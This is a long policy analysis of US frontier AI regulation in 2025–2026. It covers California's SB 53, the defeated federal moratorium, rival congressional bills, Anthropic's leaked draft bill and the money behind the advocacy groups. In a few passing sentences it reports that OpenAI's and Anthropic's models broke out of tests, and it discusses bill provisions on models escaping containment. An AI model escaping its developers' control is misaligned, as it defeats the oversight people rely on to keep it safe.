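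The order also told agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws Newsom signed that month, but neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with the approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle liability. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, starting in 2029.

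Compulsory audits would probably need another bill. California bills normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, would decide whether to sign it, so developers and advocates will have to persuade him instead.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois and call it a critical first step. But they treat some basic questions as still open, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also write that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

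Several of the report's contributors have a stake in the law. Cuéllar co-led the working group whose advice Wiener followed and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Readers might expect them to favor SB 53, so their list of what is missing is more persuasive than their praise.

### Who checks the companies

SB 53 was enough to get xAI to publish a framework, even though xAI had not endorsed the bill. Checking whether companies follow their frameworks still depends heavily on their cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, but SB 53 didn't require them to, so any of them could refuse next time.

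Outside watchdogs can compare what companies publish with what they do, as the Midas Project did. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures changes that developers made to their safety frameworks without disclosing them. Members of the public can report incidents to the state through a channel that SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up. But SB 53 doesn't let any of these outsiders demand a company's internal records or sue for penalties.

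Some groups have gone to court under other laws instead. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on one of the two laws Bonta used and seeks a court order. If the suit survives, outside groups will be able to act against developers without waiting for the state.

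For now, the state probably has a more important role than watchdogs or developers. Watchdogs can raise concerns and developers can volunteer information, but Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them. Whether a company endorsed SB 53 seems to matter much less. Anthropic supported the law and OpenAI didn't, but both separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones, and both lost control of models during testing in 2026.

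## Congress: the defeated moratorium and the rival federal bills

A federal law could override the state laws on frontier AI, and in 2025 Congress came close to passing one. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215–214. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. SB 53 was then a modest whistleblower bill, and New York hadn't passed the RAISE Act. The moratorium would have made the campaigns for both bills nearly pointless.

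Senate rules let the majority party pass a budget bill without the 60 votes that most legislation needs, but every provision has to concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

### Where the developers stood

Most of the large developers wanted something like the moratorium. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz's committee in May that following fifty different sets of rules would be very difficult. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. xAI doesn't seem to have taken a public position.

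Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote in the New York Times on 5 June that Congress should instead pass transparency rules for AI companies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He called a ten-year ban "too blunt", as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

But Amodei did not object to preemption in principle. In his essay, he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws once Congress adopted one. He objected to the moratorium because it would block state laws and put nothing in their place.

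### Who defeated it

State officials were probably the most important opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators did the same in early June. On 27 June seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Republican leaders in Congress to drop the moratorium. The governors were harder for a Republican Senate to ignore than Democrats were, because they belonged to its party and were defending their own powers.

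Common Sense Media and parents' groups warned senators that the moratorium would stop states from protecting children from AI products. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI safety groups in the same coalition, also campaigned against the clause. Their main concern, catastrophic risk, seems to have persuaded fewer senators than child safety and states' rights did.

The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to attack the laws the deal was supposed to exempt.

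Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with even Cruz voting to remove it.

### Did the opponents need Anthropic?

The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Removing the moratorium took 51 votes, and Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans. Once Blackburn changed sides, other Republicans had little reason to defend a clause that was going to lose. The outcome therefore depended on a handful of senators, and two days before the vote Cruz had seemed to be winning.

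Anthropic's opposition might have helped with those few by letting them say that not every leading developer thought the moratorium was necessary. But neither Blackburn's argument nor the governors' relied on what an AI company thought. Blackburn said that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy, and the governors' objection was about state power.

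Suppose the chance of removing the moratorium was 60% without Anthropic's opposition and 70% with it. Ten percentage points is a generous estimate of the effect of one essay and some lobbying. The probability that Anthropic's opposition was necessary for the removal would then be (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.70, or about 0.14.

The moratorium's defeat is probably the clearest win of the period that didn't depend on a developer. Advocates had some industry backing, since Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, but much larger companies supported it. The defeat is also good evidence that support from most of the industry isn't enough to get a law through Congress.

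The moratorium's defeat is weaker evidence about whether advocates can pass laws of their own, because a proposal has to get through every stage to become law and its opponents need to stop it at only one. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy usually stays as it is, so anyone defending existing law starts with an advantage. That advantage was smaller than usual here because the House had already passed the moratorium inside a bill that Republican leaders were determined to enact.

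The coalition could also be much broader because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. A governor may want to keep the power to regulate AI without wanting to use it. Sanders and Encode could both oppose the moratorium, but that doesn't mean Sanders would have supported the RAISE Act. Such a coalition can repeatedly block preemption without being able to pass any safety rules.

### Preemption returns

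Cruz kept pushing for federal rules that would replace state ones, and in November 2025 Trump asked Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Thirty-six attorneys general objected. In early December, House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill because they didn't have enough support.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following spring.

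According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but to let them keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Such a law would presumably have ended SB 53, which applies to developers regardless of how their models are used.

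Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a preemption bill and finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Transformer reported in May that her talks with Obernolte seemed to annoy Democratic leaders, who hoped to win back Congress and write their own bill.

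The result was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, which Obernolte could hardly refuse after Illinois had passed a requirement for yearly audits. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

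This freeze was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gives as examples California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content.

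Groups representing industry, civil society and labour nonetheless all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Anthropic and OpenAI had their own plans that month. On 10 June Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). OpenAI proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test every frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't have stopped a release, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology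 (2026) noted that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

### What seven weeks of criticism changed

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, says they spent seven weeks on feedback and narrowed the bill's preemption of state laws. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes the remaining preemption as a ban on new state laws about frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

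The FRONTIER Act would also have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have licensed the organisations that audit developers. The official would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Under SB 53, by contrast, developers largely set their own requirements.

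Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research group, had criticised the June draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Purser welcomed the new bill's narrower preemption and strong audits and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The consumer group Public Knowledge also supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

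In less than two months, groups that build no models therefore got much of what they had asked for. We can't give them all the credit, because Democrats and trade groups had also attacked the June draft and Trahan needed more Democratic votes. Still, LawAI had publicly asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers, and the FRONTIER Act included both.

Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, let alone become law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

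### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile Anthropic was showing lawmakers a bill of its own, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, doesn't mention Anthropic. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had been promoting since June and called them "sensible policies".

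The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to check their models every 180 days. States could no longer write their own rules on safety disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting, though they would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

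Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but advocates thought Anthropic's version was much weaker. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the three main objections.

#### Who could be an evaluator

Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves. The department could not license them or set standards for their work. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

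Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The ban on payment by result wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could hire a different evaluator next time. A few strict evaluators might still succeed if investors or insurers trusted only them, but the bill gave developers no reason to choose one.

#### How the government could stop a model

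To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to be large enough to meet the threshold in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

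In SB 53 these thresholds mainly determine what a company must assess and report, but in Anthropic's draft they would determine when the government could act. Proving that a disaster is imminent is much harder than writing a report about how one might happen.

The court would decide every issue "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin complained that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Judges usually weigh the public interest before issuing an order like this, so they would probably consider that harm anyway. But a developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had listed only the harms of a suspension.

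The draft would also prevent any other federal agency, state legislature or state court from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make such an order harder to get than under existing law. If he's right, a bill meant to give the government power over dangerous models would have removed some existing power. It might also have limited what state attorneys general could ask for in suits like the one Bonta filed against OpenAI a month later.

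Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since a government that dislikes a company could abuse a power to block dangerous models. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks, according to Lawfare. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. He quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules on anyone.

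The fear is reasonable, but the draft goes further than needed to address it. Congress could let the government suspend a model immediately and have a court review the order within a few days. That would protect a company from a long, unjustified suspension without leaving a dangerous model in use during the review.

#### Preemption without rules that can be updated

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe enough. States couldn't either, because the bill would preempt their laws on the subject. Only Congress, which has yet to pass any AI safety law, could make the rules stricter.

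Purser said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create federal rules that can evolve. This objection is especially awkward for Anthropic, which had asked for updatable rules when it endorsed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark had also recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, so fixed rules could quickly become outdated.

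### What the draft did better

Hashim acknowledged that parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act. The draft had good rules on companies' own security, and it dealt with models escaping containment and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. These were important additions after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests.

The draft would also have covered more models than the state laws do, because its threshold was 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. Evaluators would have visited twice as often as Illinois's auditors and would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

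Advocates might have welcomed these provisions in a state bill, but accepting them in a federal bill would have meant losing the state laws, and the government would have had little power to act on what the evaluators found.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded within days. He said policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, so it had written one and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. The draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

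In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company doesn't put its whole wish list in a draft, but argued that lawmakers naturally treat the text a company hands them as what it is asking for. He thought Anthropic was prepared to fix particular clauses but had not recognised why circulating the bill at all was wrong.

Cimino's promise was also fairly narrow. More precise preemption could mean that the bill overrides fewer state laws, or only that it overrides the same laws but describes them more clearly. He did not promise to give the Commerce Department its own power to block models.

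### The three bills in Congress in December

By early December members of Congress had put forward three bills stronger than Anthropic's draft. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

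| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Anthropic | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Self-certified evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
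| How the government stops a model | By persuading a federal court | By blocking it | By refusing the approval it needs for release | By blocking it, including through emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

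They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Models would have to meet government safety standards before a company released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The main drawback is that most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

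None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. In eighteen months, the main federal proposals had gone from blocking nearly all state AI rules to leaving stronger ones in force.

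| Proposal | State rules it would override |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | Much the same as the July FRONTIER Act, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
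| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | No stronger state laws |

Dropping preemption may have made a federal law harder to pass. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start. He co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act but isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

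### Amodei's November proposals

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out a much tougher plan than the leaked draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

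These proposals are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own draft. Blocking a training run means acting before there is a finished model to evaluate, when the government would struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent. Anthropic would therefore have to change the draft's legal test to turn Amodei's plan into a bill.

Some of the November plan was probably coming even without the backlash. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, before the draft leaked, and Cimino said Anthropic hadn't yet worked out how to write those ideas into law. Criticism of the draft may have made Anthropic publish the plan sooner or be more specific about the government's powers.

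Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that large companies were asking for rules that would help them and hurt their competitors. So a developer's support can make a safety proposal easier to attack.

### Who influenced whom?

Advocates clearly had some power over Anthropic. Within days of the leak, the company, which was about to become the most valuable AI developer on the stock market, was explaining itself to a few small nonprofits and bloggers. It "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language, a concession these critics won with no developer on their side.

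They could do this because Anthropic cares about its reputation for safety. Its employees and some of its customers chose it partly for that reason. Encode could hardly embarrass Meta by calling its policies weak, since Meta has never claimed to lead on AI safety. Advocates may therefore have the most influence over the developer that already agrees with them most, and much less over those they most need to change.

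The advocates' influence also depended on someone leaking the draft to Politico. Anthropic had shown it to congressional offices but apparently not to Encode, even though the two had worked for the same bill a year earlier. Without the leak, lawmakers might have put parts of the draft into a bill before any advocate had read it.

That access is the best evidence of Anthropic's power over Congress. Policymakers asked the company for a bill, and it could supply 37 pages of legal text. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. Such a draft can also shape what legislators consider reasonable. If the developer best known for caution doesn't ask for binding safety standards, a lawmaker who wants them may look extreme.

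There is little sign that Anthropic's draft shaped the three December bills. They let the government block models without first winning in court, and they leave stronger state laws in place. The features they share with the draft, such as a regulator in the Commerce Department and regular evaluations, were already in the July FRONTIER Act.

The break-ins over the summer and the Democrats' victory in the November elections probably did more than either Anthropic or its critics to make stricter bills possible. But Anthropic's draft could become important later. If Republicans insist that any federal law include preemption, negotiators will need wording that both parties and at least some developers can accept, and Anthropic has promised to write some.

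## How independent the outside advocates are

If Anthropic had quietly paid for the campaigns behind the state laws, it would make little sense to separate advocates' wins from developers' wins. For example, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without a developer's endorsement, but that would be poor evidence of outside leverage if a developer had funded the campaign. However, a company can fund a group without having any say in what the group demands. The test of a group's independence is what it does when its interests conflict with the company's.

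### Who pays the sponsors of SB 53

According to its *Donate* page, Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from rank-and-file employees, and has received some from staff at every frontier developer. Its other funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The page gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of Encode's budget comes from developers' employees.

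Encode's policy doesn't mention investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and so gains if Anthropic does well. But he also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which he probably didn't do to protect his investment. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, years before he founded xAI. Encode therefore has indirect financial links to two rival developers through these funders, but neither link is strong evidence that a developer influences it.

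Economic Security California Action is the California affiliate of the Economic Security Project, a national group. The Economic Security Project's *Funding Disclosure* (2022) lists the Ford, Rockefeller and Kresge foundations and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, but no AI developer. The list dates from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the group's funders may have changed by the time of SB 53.

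The Secure AI Project doesn't appear to publish a list of donors. Its founder, Nick Beckstead, came from philanthropy and advocacy. In *About Me* (2025), he describes jobs at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and at the Center for AI Safety, but none at a frontier developer.

Still, many people who fund AI safety, work on it at a developer or campaign for it come from the same movement, effective altruism, which tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that the movement partly explains why developers' employees give so much to politicians. Transformer is itself connected to the movement through its main donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

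### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

The clearest financial tie between a developer and an advocacy group is Anthropic's support for Public First Action. This nonprofit campaigns for AI safeguards and is affiliated with three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift on 12 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and gave another $20 million on 21 July.

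Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence any federal, state or local election. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, treated the first gift as election money, as many people did at the time. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a group that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections.

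Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first gift was at most a quarter of that. After the second gift, its share was at most 40%, and lower if anyone else gave in July. Citation Needed, an independent researcher's tracker of technology money in politics, calls Anthropic the network's chief funder. Anthropic may well be the largest single donor, but it probably hasn't provided most of the money.

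We don't know who gave the rest, because nonprofits like Public First Action don't have to name their donors. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Anthropic employees may have provided much of the remainder. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this secrecy, which makes it harder for Public First Action to complain about its opponents' hidden motives.

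Anthropic's donations to Public First Action can't explain California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The group launched after Newsom had signed SB 53, which other organisations had sponsored, and Anthropic first donated two months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The money could have affected legislation in Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress.

### What developers' employees give

By Transformer's count, Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI's employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. The two candidates who received the most from Anthropic's staff were Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Both were running for Congress. Bores announced his candidacy in October 2025, four months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, so donations to that campaign can't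 explain the vote.

Larger sums went to super PACs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, one of Public First Action's super PACs, in May 2026. Five Anthropic employees together gave it another $2.2 million. These donations total $3.2 million, nearly as much as the $3.4 million that the super PAC raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

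Employees don't necessarily share their company's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC. OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and about $400,000 to super PACs supporting him. An engineer at Google DeepMind gave Public First $250,000. The split between Brockman and OpenAI's employees suggests that a donation from an employee doesn't give the company control over the recipient.

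Anthropic's influence is harder to separate from that of its employee donors, because Amodei and those donors support the same causes. They may agree with one another, but a group that depends on the employees' donations would still risk losing them by attacking the company.

### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million (Fortune, 2025). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network says it wants a single federal rulebook, and its critics say it wants as little regulation as possible. OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal and that it isn't involved in the elections, though Lehane acknowledged advising Brockman on political spending "in a very general way".

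Meta has put its own money into super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million to two newer super PACs. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) instead reports that the $65 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project and Meta's California fund. Meta's total could therefore be $65 million or at least $110 million, depending on whether the reports describe the same money.

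| Network | Main known donors | Money raised or committed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | More than $140 million by April 2026, by its own count | One federal rulebook that overrides state AI laws |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million to $110 million by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Anthropic, and employees of several developers | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own count, plus $20 million from Anthropic in July | Stronger safeguards |

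The figure for Leading the Future comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group's three super PACs reported less in election filings, $75.8 million raised by July, according to Citation Needed. Axios' figure may include pledges and money for Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Supporters of regulation probably could not have matched this spending without people who work at developers. The sponsors of SB 53 had no comparable fund in 2025 but still won, so the money wasn't necessary for that law. It may matter more now that their opponents are spending heavily on elections.

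### What happened to Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with him, said the campaign was entirely about that law. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, estimates that super PACs that support AI safety spent $19 million in Bores's favour. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a lower total of $21.3 million for both sides, apparently because he counts only the two main networks.

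Bores lost by four points. Micah Lasher won with 39% to his 35%, according to City & State (2026).

Leading the Future had helped defeat the RAISE Act's author, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. On election night, he told both camps that he wouldn't take direction from either.

The result is weak evidence of whether industry attacks can defeat a candidate. Lasher was the favorite and the choice of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Most voters also probably chose for reasons other than AI, which ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a national survey that Rogelberg cites.

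It's also hard to say how Bores would have done if Leading the Future hadn't opposed him. He would have faced fewer hostile ads, but he would have been less well known and had less support. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen launched a super PAC, You Can Push Back, that spent nearly $2 million on him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Some of Public First's money would presumably have gone elsewhere too.

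Known donations from Anthropic staff made up at most about $4 million of the $19 million in support for Bores, or roughly a fifth. Amodei and the five employees gave $3.2 million to Public First, which also backed other candidates. Another Anthropic researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to a separate group supporting Bores. Anthropic's own gift could not be used in the race. The true share could be higher, because Public First Action's undisclosed donors may include more Anthropic employees.

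A super PAC can also influence politicians who never face its ads. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, Newsday reported. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said both networks were sending politicians a signal, with one threatening those who regulate without the industry and the other promising to protect them. Members of Congress still put forward three strong AI bills after Bores lost, so the threat hasn't worked very well there, although we can't know how many legislators it deterred from writing one.

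The two networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. By then Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

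### Where advocates get their people and information

People who have worked at the companies have supplied advocates with arguments and credibility since the fight over SB 1047. In August 2024 two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill. The following month more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. Unlike outside advocates, former employees can describe what they saw inside a company.

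SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly help the state, since they cover reports to the authorities rather than to groups like Encode.

Advocates also relied on what developers had already published. Economic Security California Action promoted SB 53 as turning the leading companies' voluntary commitments into law. If none of those companies had published a safety framework, the bill's sponsors would have had to design one themselves and persuade legislators that it was practical.

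Other campaigns needed much less from the companies. Opponents of the federal moratorium argued mainly from child safety and states' rights, and parents and governors could make those arguments without knowing how OpenAI tests its models. The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex from public documents. Even Encode began outside the industry. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, a year before Anthropic was founded, to campaign against the use of risk-assessment algorithms in California's courts.

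### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 spares smaller companies and that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard.

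Sacks was right that Anthropic had something to gain, since it already did most of what SB 53 required. Its own transparency proposal would also have covered more mid-sized competitors than the final law does. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Anthropic's involvement in state bills led investors to create Leading the Future, so Sacks wasn't alone in seeing the company as the main force behind those bills.

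Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of where these laws came from. Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken his first bill, and no frontier developer had endorsed the RAISE Act when it passed. The heavier duties in SB 53 do not apply to start-ups, which a company trying to keep out new rivals would want to burden. They fall mainly on Anthropic's largest competitors, which can easily afford them.

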